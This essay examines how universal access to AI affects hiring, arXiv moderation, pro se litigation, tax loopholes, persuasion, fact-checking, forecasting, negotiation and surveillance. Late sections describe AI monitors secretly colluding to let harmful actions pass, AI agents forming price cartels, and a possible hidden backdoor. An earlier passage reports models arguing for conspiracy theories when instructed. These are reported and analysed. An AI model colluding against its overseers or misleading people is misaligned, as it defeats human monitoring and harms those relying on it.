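The best evidence on hiring comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. About 60 replies arrive within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so employers need a quick way to choose. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer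 had spent on the proposal.

Before people had language models, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favour these proposals, because freelancers who put in more effort both wrote proposals that fitted the job better and were more likely to complete it.

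Once language models were common, employers would pay much less for a proposal tailored to the job, and the score stopped predicting who would complete the work. The site had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and among proposals written with it, those with higher scores tended to have taken less effort.

To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages made up for worse workers, and the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%. Most of the harm therefore fell on able freelancers, who tend to have higher costs and can't easily compete on price.

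The simulation assumes that employers lose this signal and find no replacement. They couldn't have relied on reputation instead, because the details visible on the site, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. But real employers can hold interviews or pay for a short trial, which should reduce the harm.

Data from Upwork, another freelancing site, fit the same pattern. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that after ChatGPT's release, clients in the kinds of work most exposed to AI put less weight on freelancers' skills and experience and more on price. This could be because the signals became weaker, or because AI does more of the work and freelancers need less skill.

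Cover letters may have lost less value. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight, so it didn't win these applicants more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on excellent letters written by people. This helps good writers only if recruiters can recognise their letters. Cui, Dias and Ye note that employers struggle to do so and that detection software makes many mistakes.

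### The cap on research papers

Researchers use the website arXiv to share papers before journals have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people can write papers. Moderators previously had to restrain only the few people who went far beyond that limit. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has therefore allowed each person only two new submissions a month while it looks for a better solution. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers, which took up so much of the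 moderators' time that good papers could wait days or weeks.

Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of about 3% over the previous two years. There is no sign yet of a slowdown, though one month is too little to judge by.

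A cap on each person does little to limit total submissions if the growth comes from many people each submitting one or two papers. It also applies only to the submitter, not every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. The cap could still achieve what Dietterich wants without lowering the total if it stops a few people from submitting dozens of papers.

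Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that, with the cap, arXiv is letting its volunteers' available time limit how much science enters the record. Avasthi points out that a researcher with automated experiments and AI assistance can now get real results in days instead of months, and that rejected papers count towards the limit. Productive researchers have a fair complaint, but moderators can't read twice as many papers just because science has sped up.

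arXiv had already tried other filters. It stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, and in January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for people who submit unchecked AI text, such as invented references. Experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

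### Court cases without lawyers

American federal courts can't cap the number of lawsuits or close for a month, and only Congress can add judges. From 2005 to 2022, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved people without lawyers ("pro se" litigants). Shah and Levy, who studied more than 4.5 million cases, found that the share rose to 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,200 a year to 41,490. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 as of May, which suggests another record year.

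Each case also creates more work. A case's docket lists every filing, order and hearing. By mid-2025 a case without a lawyer generated about 23 entries in its first 180 days, up from 17. With more cases as well, the total for each court was 158% higher than before AI. Cases with lawyers also grew, from about 18 entries to 22 or 23, so lawyers are probably using AI too. Courts are coping so far, and still resolve cases as quickly as before.

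It is uncertain how much of this increase is due to AI. The increase is concentrated in cases that mainly require writing a clear account of what happened, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and almost absent in patent and securities fraud cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* replies that poorer people bring the simple cases, and that rising household debt and weaker federal enforcement could have driven them to court.

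Hard times do seem to bring more people to court without lawyers. Their filings rose nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013, around the Great Recession, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Georgetown Law puts the rise at 42% between 2008 and 2012. Even 42% is much less than the recent increase of 79% over the earlier average, so the economy probably doesn't explain all of the recent increase.

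Direct evidence of AI use supports the same conclusion. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints (the documents that begin a lawsuit), including some written by lawyers. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% from early 2026. According to Georgetown's reply, detectors often wrongly flag writing by people who aren't native English speakers. But this detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints written before 2023, so false alarms can't account for much of the rise.

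Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for typical signs of AI in the style of complaints by people without lawyers. Complaints with these signs cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the others. But among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with these signs and 53.6% of the others. Writing a complaint full of citations used to take research, but such a complaint no longer shows that somebody has done any. Shah and Levy found little change in outcomes across all cases without lawyers. Both results could be right if the most careful users of AI leave few traces of it in their writing.

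### The people the old filters kept out

Effort was never a fair measure of merit. In the earlier example, suppose 50 of the 200 able people find writing in English so hard that applying costs them 12. They don't apply, although they are as able as the others, so the institution gets only 150 applications. When AI cuts everyone's cost to 1, all 200 able people apply, but so do the 800 less able people.

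The institution can benefit if it can afford to read every application. If each application costs £10 to read properly, reading 1,000 costs £10,000, compared with £1,500 for the previous 150. The extra £8,500 finds another 50 able people, at £170 each. An employer filling permanent jobs might happily pay that, but a website that depends on volunteers can't.

Language has also been a filter at arXiv. Physics Today reported that more than 45 people posted objections when arXiv announced that every submission would need an English version. arXiv introduced the rule partly because moderators can't judge papers in languages they can't read. AI floods those moderators with submissions, but it also helps authors whom the old system held back, because AI translation makes the rule much easier to follow.

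In court, the clearest gain is in settlements. Before AI, about 390 cases without lawyers settled within 180 days of filing each quarter, and by mid-2025 more than 900 did. Outright victories are still below 1% of the cases that end within 180 days. Some defendants probably settle weak claims to save legal fees, but many of the extra plaintiffs must have had a real grievance. Cohen-Sasson warns that AI may give people "access to drafting" without giving them justice, but adds that being heard can matter even to people who lose.

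The new plaintiffs aren't mainly the poorest. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who got the court fee waived fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. The number with waivers rose by about 30%, though, because there were many more plaintiffs.

An application that drafts complaints for anyone therefore doesn't clearly fail the test. It gives courts more work than they planned for, but it also gives people a new way to enforce their rights. Whether courts become less stable depends largely on whether they can speed up their own work. Companies can use the same tools, and Georgetown Law is more worried about debt collectors who file lawsuits in bulk and win when the other side doesn't respond. AI could also make it easier for debtors to respond.

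### Loopholes in the law

Tax systems also rely on loopholes being expensive to find, since most people can't afford the advice it takes. Schneier suggests on his blog, Schneier on Security, that AI will find tax loopholes the way it finds software flaws. A tax code resembles a program, since it takes in facts about a person or company and produces a bill. AI could search the codes of many countries together for combinations of rules that no adviser has noticed. Many of its ideas wouldn't work, but lawyers and accountants could check them and sell the ones that did. Schneier is confident that the big investment banks are already doing this in secret.

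The defender is much slower here than in software. If advisers can start selling a scheme three months after finding it and the government takes three years to change the law, people can use it for 33 months. Lobbyists can lengthen the delay. Schneier's example is the carried interest loophole, which American investors have used for decades despite several attempts to close it.

Universal access would change who benefits from a tax loophole. If 5,000 rich clients each save £100,000, the government loses £500 million. If five million people each use AI to save £1,000, it loses £5 billion. Ministers would find the bigger loss harder to ignore, but closing the loophole would anger five million voters.

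Tax authorities would have the same tools and could use them to check a new law before parliament passes it, as programmers can check code before releasing it. This would help less with the existing tax code, which has accumulated over many years and has influential defenders. Schneier's forecast is speculative but plausible, and it also applies to food safety and environmental rules.

### What societies do when everyone gains a new power

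Samuel Hammond describes the wider pattern in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation. He imagines that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothes. The glasses could help people notice a friend's tumour early, but nobody would have any privacy, because people built their homes and chose their clothes for a world where others could see only ordinary light.

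Hammond sees three ways for society to respond. People can change their culture and stop minding who sees them, adapt with lead underwear and thicker walls, or regulate the glasses, which means giving the state power to inspect everyone's. A voluntary agreement not to use the glasses wouldn't last, because each person gains by using them whatever the others do.

Institutions are already trying all three responses with AI. Employers who stop reading cover letters are changing their culture, those who switch to trial tasks are adapting, and arXiv is regulating with its cap and ban. Voluntary restraint fails for the reason Hammond gives. An applicant who spends a day on a letter that others produce in a minute gains nothing if employers can't tell the difference.

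Hammond expects the spread of AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which he links to civil wars and eventually to the modern nation state. The comparison is loose because, by his own account, the English Civil War came two centuries after the press was invented, and it had many other causes. His underlying idea is more useful. He argues in a later essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that how hard it is to bargain and coordinate shapes institutions, so an institution built around that difficulty may stop working when bargaining and coordinating become easier. He would speed up defensive uses of AI to make adapting easier than regulating.

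### Whom each response excludes

Every replacement for effort keeps somebody out, and often not the people the institution had in mind.

| Response | What it achieves | Who may lose out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fees | Each attempt costs money | Poor people who can't get a waiver |
| Caps | One person can't send hundreds of items | Very productive people, especially those who work alone |
| Identity checks | One person can't pose as many | People without documents, or with good reason to stay anonymous |
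| Endorsements | An established member vouches for each newcomer | People without contacts |
| Interviews | Applicants have to answer for themselves | People who are nervous, far away or short of time |
| AI readers | The institution can consider everything | People whose work is good but unusual |

Fees work best when applicants know how good they are. Suppose again that passing is worth 10, and that a careful reader would pass half of the able applicants and 5% of the less able. Before any fee, an able applicant gains 5 on average from applying and a less able one gains 0.5. If AI makes applying almost free, both apply. A fee of 1 would deter the less able and leave the able with an average gain of 4.

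People often misjudge their chances, though, or have other reasons to try. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, and many kept suing even though a federal case costs $405 to file. Raising the fee would mainly deter people with little money, whether or not they had a good case. A deposit that the court refunded for serious claims would be fairer, but plaintiffs would still have to find the money first.

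For public consultations, identity checks are probably more useful than fees. If officials receive 10,000 letters, they need to know whether the letters came from 10,000 people or from one person with an AI. An identity check shows this without penalising people who used AI to express their own views, though it doesn't show whether the letters are true. Officials can also avoid the problem by inviting a random sample of the public to comment.

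Interviews restore some of the lost information, but they take up the institution's time. Interviewing 60 applicants for one small coding job for 15 minutes each would take 15 hours, possibly longer than the job itself. A short paid trial for three or four of them makes more sense. If the employer would allow AI on the job, it can allow it in the trial too, because the trial then shows how well each applicant would do the actual work.

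Courts have fewer options because they can't turn people away. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* reports that some federal judges want courts to change how they manage cases instead of restricting access. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to junior judges, or even creating a new lower court that sorts them mostly with AI. They would also consider relaxing the guidance that stops federal judges from drafting opinions with AI.

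AI readers can help institutions keep up with AI writers, since they can get faster and cheaper at the same rate. But institutions that use the same AI reader may all make the same mistakes, which is less likely with separate human readers. Suppose that each of three journals wrongly rejects 5% of good papers. If their reviewers make mistakes independently, a good paper has about a one in 8,000 chance of being rejected by all three. If all three use the same AI reader, the chance could be close to one in 20, and the same unusual papers would be rejected everywhere. Journals can limit this by using different systems and by having people read a random sample of the papers that the AI rejects.

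## Tools for persuading, checking claims and making agreements

Journals that use the same AI reader will all make its mistakes, and so would voters who all asked one chatbot what to believe. Some people also try to mislead voters. If an honest campaigner and a liar have the same AI, its effects might cancel out, as they roughly do when two armies buy the same rifle. But some tools may help honest people more than liars even when everyone has them, and those tools should pass the test fairly easily.

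### Symmetric and asymmetric weapons

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander drew this distinction in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. A symmetric weapon works equally well for good and bad people. Violence is symmetric because a fascist can punch as hard as anyone else. Documentaries are also symmetric, because a health agency can film a moving story about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos.

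An asymmetric weapon is stronger in the hands of good people. Alexander's example is patient argument in good faith, because people who are right can usually find better evidence. A side with only symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence, perhaps because it has the better speaker. Alexander still thinks people should use symmetric weapons, since their opponents will.

Opponents may help each other build an asymmetric weapon. In Alexander's parable, a psychiatrist has a patient who believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. Neither can force the other to take medication, so they agree that both will take it, and whichever one is deluded recovers. Both agree because each expects to be proved right, and political rivals might accept a fair method of checking facts for the same reason.

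The advantage doesn't have to be large. If 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of judging a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Real people read the same newspapers and repeat each other's mistakes, so they do worse.

Alexander later worried, in Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019), that the asymmetry could favour the wrong side. For example, villagers might soak a root for days before eating it without knowing that this removes a poison. A clever newcomer could persuade them that the soaking was a waste of time, and people would die from the poison.

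### Persuasion

AI persuasion favours true claims only if they are easier to argue for than false ones. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that if the truth has little or no advantage, more capable models could produce persuasive arguments for any position.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models, covering 707 political issues. The researchers told each model which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. The versions tested raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among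 people who disagreed at the start. Around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to each person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

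Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on giving information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A typical conversation therefore contained nine or ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

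False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This is mildly good news for honest users, who lose little persuasiveness by telling the truth. But it doesn't give them an advantage over a liar who can produce just as many claims.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked almost 4,000 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot, which argued either for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference too small to be meaningful. Ordinary GPT-4o gave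 similar results, and people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them.

Arguing for the truth had other advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely to change someone's mind completely and had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. False beliefs were also easy to correct. When the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims, belief fell to about six points below where it had started. But a liar could also speak second and call the truth a lie, so this doesn't show who would win a longer argument.

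Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected how well it debunked them. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to mislead, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed such instructions. Safeguards like these can give true claims an advantage over false ones, but only if liars can't choose another model, which they could do under universal access. In the British experiments, extra training made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

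Even the truthful version raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. It picked out suspicious facts and left out their context, which is hard for a fact-checker to catch because each statement is true.

AI has also become more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, debaters who had trained against it did just as well.

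If every campaign had this AI, having the better speaker would matter less, which would remove some of the luck that Alexander complains about. But money might matter more, since a campaign with ten times the budget could hold ten times as many conversations. An AI persuader still wouldn't be stabilising, because it works about as well for a liar as for anyone else.

### Checking claims

Anyone who hears a suspicious claim can ask another AI about it. On the social network X, people made more than 1.5 million such requests in English to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, according to *@Grok Is This True?*. *Fact-check?* (2026) compared Grok's ratings of 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. By this measure, Grok was about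 as good as another professional, but professionals often disagree about the posts people ask about.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans check political headlines using chatbots with either a left-wing or a right-wing slant. Both chatbots were right about most headlines, and people usually believed them even when they didn't share the chatbot's politics. In the first of two experiments, a correct verdict on a true headline raised trust by 0.93 points on a five-point scale.

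An incorrect verdict on a true headline lowered trust by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct verdict raised it. A chatbot that is right about 90% of true headlines would therefore raise trust in them by about 0.74 points on average. If its owner secretly set it to be wrong about 90% of them, and people reacted in the same way, it would lower trust by about 0.77 points. An AI fact-checker can therefore lower trust in true headlines for a dishonest owner about as much as it raises trust for an honest one.

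Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people asking chatbots about subjects such as physics and probability learned which ones to trust only when they were told the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a consistently correct chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without it, the correct chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

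Each person had only five conversations, and people might learn more over months of use. But many political claims are never confirmed or refuted. AI advice about fixing a boiler is asymmetric because people can see whether the boiler works afterwards, while advice about a foreign government's secret intentions may stay symmetric for years.

A well-designed checking system can make up for some of this. Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts, shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. A liar can use a good AI to write thousands of notes but still has to persuade people on both sides.

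In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note-writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 written by people. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human-written ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human-written ones, but that comparison is unfair to the AI because it could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. People had often written a note by then, and earlier notes collect more ratings.

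These ratings show that people found the notes helpful, not that the notes were true. A misleading note could get good ratings if it annoyed nobody, and someone with many fake accounts could stage disagreements between them. The system is still harder to abuse than a chatbot whose owner alone decides what it will say.

It also keeps many people's judgement in the process. If all 1,001 people in the earlier example asked one chatbot that was right 90% of the time, each of them would be much better informed, but the majority would still be right only 90% of the time because their opinions would no longer be independent. Whoever controlled the chatbot could also change all their minds at once.

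### Forecasting and lie detection

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, whereas political arguments usually lack that feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 AI had probably matched people with outstanding forecasting records. Professionals still beat bots in a contest that the forecasting website Metaculus ran on events from January to May 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gave the best AIs a score of about 31 in July, compared with 36 for the top professionals, and expected the AIs to catch up.

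If everyone had a good AI forecaster, it would be harder to sell people a doomed investment or mislead them about how long a war will last. A dishonest government could still publish a false forecast, but people could compare it with their own forecasts and later with what happened.

Shared forecasts could prevent wars. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each would lose 5 in a war, whoever won. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 − 5 = 55 by fighting. Those expectations add up to 110, so no division of the territory can satisfy both. If a forecaster they both trust gives each a 50% chance, each expects only 45 from war, so both would prefer an equal split, which gives them 50 each.

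Forecasting can also help an aggressor. A state could use it to find the week when its neighbour's army would be least ready, and a burglar could use it to predict when a family will be out. So whether a forecasting tool is stabilising if everyone has it depends on what it predicts. A tool that predicts inflation or harvests probably is, but one that predicts the best moment to attack is not.

A reliable lie detector looks like an ideal asymmetric weapon, since only an honest person could volunteer to use it, but it would have to be extremely accurate. If 50 of 1,000 job applicants are lying and a detector is right 90% of the time, it flags 45 liars and 95 honest people. At 99% accuracy, it flags about 50 liars and about ten honest people.

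Universal access also lets liars practise against the detector, which honest people have no reason to do. A liar who has a 10% chance of fooling it with any one version of a story can try ten versions at home, and has about a 65% chance of finding at least one that works. The detector would also miss people who mislead with true statements, as GPT-4o did when it could use only accurate arguments. A government that can question its citizens with such a machine gains a powerful means of surveillance.

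### How people could become better or worse informed

All these tools will affect people at the same time. In the best case described in an essay by the research organisation Forethought, people could check within seconds where a claim came from, see how often a politician has been right, and get forecasts that only experts can make now. Knowledge that currently stays within small groups of specialists would reach everyone who needed it.

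AI could also leave people worse informed without anyone intending it. The internet could fill up with text that looks plausible but is wrong, events could move too fast to follow, and people who let AI think for them might lose the ability to check it. Some people would deliberately spread propaganda or sabotage the tools that others use to find the truth.

Forethought thinks the outcome could easily be extreme because both good and bad conditions reinforce themselves. Well-informed people are better at choosing reliable tools, which keep them well informed. People who trust a bad source may rely on it to decide which other sources to avoid, as members of cults do. AI adds another feedback loop, because developers train new models partly on the output of older ones. People adapt to new kinds of deception, but Forethought worries that they will do so too slowly.

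This argument draws on the Scientific Revolution and cults, which are unusual cases. Most societies have fallen somewhere between them. But if Forethought is right, the test becomes harder to apply, because the same tools could lead to two different end states depending on which came first. People who already had good ways of checking claims might cope well with AI persuaders, but if the persuaders came first, people might never come to trust the tools for checking claims.

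Forethought identifies some tools that favour the defender. One traces where a picture or claim came from, and another highlights manipulative language. Politicians would respond to the highlighting tool with subtler language, but Forethought expects the benefit to outweigh this. Tracing sources is probably the safer choice for a funder, because a source history is hard to fake and the tool doesn't have to judge what is true.

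### Cooperative skill

People who agree on the facts can still fail to reach a deal. If a seller would accept £200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to £220,000, both can gain from a sale. But each hides their limit to get a better price, and they may bluff until one walks away.

Allan Dafoe, who works at Google DeepMind and helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, described a possible solution in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The buyer and seller would each tell an AI agent their real limit, and the two agents would negotiate in a sealed system that could reveal only an agreed price or that there was no deal. Neither person would have to worry about giving away information, so they would be much more likely to agree on a price such as £210,000.

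Dafoe calls this ability cooperative skill and distinguishes it from a kind disposition. A kind agent might offer the seller £219,000 out of sympathy, which the buyer wouldn't want. A skilled agent stays loyal to the buyer but is good at finding deals that benefit both sides. It has to work out what the other side wants, share information without exposing its client, and make promises that others can rely on. Today's chatbots seem kind, but Dafoe thinks their cooperative skill is an open question because they mostly deal with one person at a time.

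The Cooperative AI programme is based on the hypothesis that making everyone better at cooperating is good for society overall. This is very close to the universal-access test, because "everyone" includes people with bad intentions. Dafoe calls cooperative skill dual-use and accepts that it will help antisocial people too. He thinks the hypothesis is probably true, because there is more to gain from good agreements than to lose from harmful ones.

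Dafoe's main analogy is trade. When two countries start trading, a third may lose a customer, but it can look for other customers and for something else it does well. Dafoe argues that trade eventually benefits virtually everyone. History seems to offer only weak evidence for the wider claim. People have become better at cooperating over the centuries and most now live better than their ancestors did, but science and medicine also improved over the same period.

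The possible benefits are largest between governments, where a failure to cooperate can lead to war and no court can force powerful states to keep their promises. AI might help by checking whether states obey a treaty. Dafoe credits Carl Shulman with a more ambitious idea, in which two rivals' AIs build a third AI together and each can confirm that it has no secret bias. The rivals then let the third AI settle their disputes. Dafoe warns against counting on this, partly because a hidden backdoor could be very hard to detect.

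Commercial pressure will produce some cooperative skill anyway, since an agent that can't make deals is of little use. Dafoe argues for funding it so that the skill arrives early, before AI agents become powerful enough for their failures to be disastrous.

### A bargain that leaves someone out

An agreement makes the people in it better off, but it can harm everyone else. For example, two companies might make test kits for £5 each and sell them to a hospital. The hospital would pay up to £20 each for the first 60 kits and up to £10 each for another 40.

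While the companies compete, the price is £6 and the hospital buys all 100 kits. The companies make a combined profit of £100. The hospital gains £14 on each of the first 60 kits and £4 on each of the other 40, for a total of £1,000.

Now the companies' AI agents agree to charge £18 per kit. The hospital buys only 60 kits and gains £2 on each. The companies gain £680 between them, and the hospital loses £880. The £200 difference is the value of the 40 kits that the companies no longer make.

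Universal access would give the hospital a skilled agent too. That agent could offer the companies £780 to go back to the old price, which would be better for all three than the cartel.

| | Companies' gain | Hospital's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies compete | £100 | £1,000 | £1,100 |
| Companies form a cartel | £780 | £120 | £900 |
| Hospital pays them to end the cartel | £880 | £220 | £1,100 |

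The waste disappears, but the hospital is still £780 worse off than when the companies competed, because it has in effect paid them to stop harming it. Giving everyone cooperative skill can raise the total without protecting the people who were better off when others couldn't cooperate. Competition law exists for this reason, and it would be harder to enforce if agents could settle on a high price without anyone telling them to.

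The trade analogy works better if the hospital can buy from somebody else. A third company could undercut the cartel, unless its agent joined too. The analogy fails completely for those who have nothing to offer or can't negotiate. In the interview, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours gives the example of farm animals, which have suffered enormously as people have become better at working together.

Criminals may gain more from cooperative AI than honest companies. An honest company can already sign a contract and go to court if its partner cheats. A drug gang can't, so it relies on threats and family ties, which limit how many people it can work with. Software that made promises reliable without a court would remove that limit. But governments also have no court that can enforce its rulings on them, so they would benefit for the same reason. The hypothesis depends a good deal on whether preventing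 a war or a climate disaster would do more good than the extra crime would do harm. It probably would, if governments use the tools.

### When the AI systems cooperate with each other

AI systems might also cooperate against the people they work for. Many safety plans use one AI to watch another. Using several monitors adds little if they all miss the same actions, and monitors that secretly worked together could let every harmful action through. Dafoe thinks such collusion is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of the research and should be near the top of the agenda.

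Even honest AI systems could leave people out of agreements. They may be able to exchange long messages in seconds and prove to each other how they will behave, which people can't do. If so, they might make most of their deals with each other, and a person without an AI agent could end up like the hospital outside the cartel. Dafoe doesn't think this is certain, because AI systems may have stranger goals than people and hide them better, which could make it harder for them to trust each other than it is for people.

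The danger is smaller when AI proposes an agreement and people decide whether to accept it. Google DeepMind, Dafoe's employer, has built the Habermas Machine, which summarises a group's political views and drafts a statement they might all support. Dafoe says it did this better than the human mediators in the company's study. Someone in the group could still lie about their views, but the others would read the draft before agreeing to it. Waiting for people to decide is slower than letting AI agents settle everything between themselves. The delay hardly matters for a treaty that takes years to negotiate, but it would make the method unusable in markets where software trades thousands of times a second.

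## Access for everyone compared with access for one or a few

For the hospital that faced a cartel, universal access to negotiating agents was worse than no access but better than exclusive access. Many applications are like this, so anyone using the test has to say what they are comparing universal access with.

For example, a city can have no surveillance cameras, cameras that only the police can use, cameras that a chosen few can use, or cameras that everyone can use.

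### Two cities full of cameras

David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, opens *The Transparent Society* (1998) by comparing two imagined cities and asking readers where they would rather live. Both cities have a camera on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In the first, only the police can see the pictures. In the second, anyone can look through any camera, including those in police stations and in the room where officers watch the network. A woman walking home there can check who is round the next corner, and an officer arresting a shoplifter follows the rules carefully because strangers may be watching.

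Brin expects readers to prefer the second city, even if they dislike both. He argues that a city without cameras is not possible, because no law can stop cameras from getting smaller and cheaper, and the rich and powerful would use them secretly anyway.

The benefits may be smaller than he thought. He reports that after the English town of King's Lynn installed 60 cameras, crime in and near the areas they covered fell to a seventieth of its earlier level. Cameras alone are unlikely to have caused such a large fall, and some of the crime may have moved elsewhere. But any fall in crime would probably be similar in both cities, so it isn't a reason to prefer either one.

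AI makes it more important who has access to a city's cameras. If one person can watch ten screens, a city with 10,000 cameras needs 1,000 people watching at any time, or 3,000 over three shifts. Few police forces could afford that, so nobody watched most of the footage. AI can search all of it for one face. A resident who can look through any single camera then has far less power than an officer who can follow somebody across the whole city.

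Giving everyone the search tool as well would create other problems, some of which Brin foresaw. He asks whether anyone could still be anonymous in a crowd, and whether people would start wearing masks. He also asks whether the city should keep convicted criminals off the network, since they could use it to follow someone home. A violent man could find where his former wife now lives. As with weapons, a few dangerous users matter more than the average one, although each can harm far fewer people with a search tool than with a weapon.

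### When the watchers are more powerful than the watched

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) objects that letting people watch each other doesn't make them equal if they had unequal power to begin with. When a police officer asks for your identity card, the officer can search databases, open a record on you or put you on a watch list. Seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power.

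Schneier suggests treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. Suppose the police have a power of 3 and a resident has a power of 1. Without cameras, each has 2 units of information about the other, which is worth 2³ = 8 to the police and 2¹ = 2 to the resident. Access to cameras raises either side's information to 4 units.

| Who can use the cameras | Value to the police | Value to the resident | Police advantage |
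| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 8 | 2 | 4 times |
| Only the police | 64 | 2 | 32 times |
| Everyone | 64 | 4 | 16 times |

On these made-up numbers, Brin and Schneier can both be right. Opening the cameras to everyone halves the advantage the police would have if they alone could use them, but still leaves the police with four times the advantage they would have in a city without cameras.

Schneier's own proposal depends on who is being watched. He wants cameras on police officers and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, because openness there narrows the gap in power, while forcing ordinary people to be open widens it. His example is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting in New York in 2005. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the questioning on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years in prison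 instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and that powerful people will write the definition and exploit every exception. He also thinks people can raise their exponent by joining together. A campaign group with 100,000 members can hire lawyers and go through police records in a way no single member could. Powerful groups can also watch each other, as regulators watch companies.

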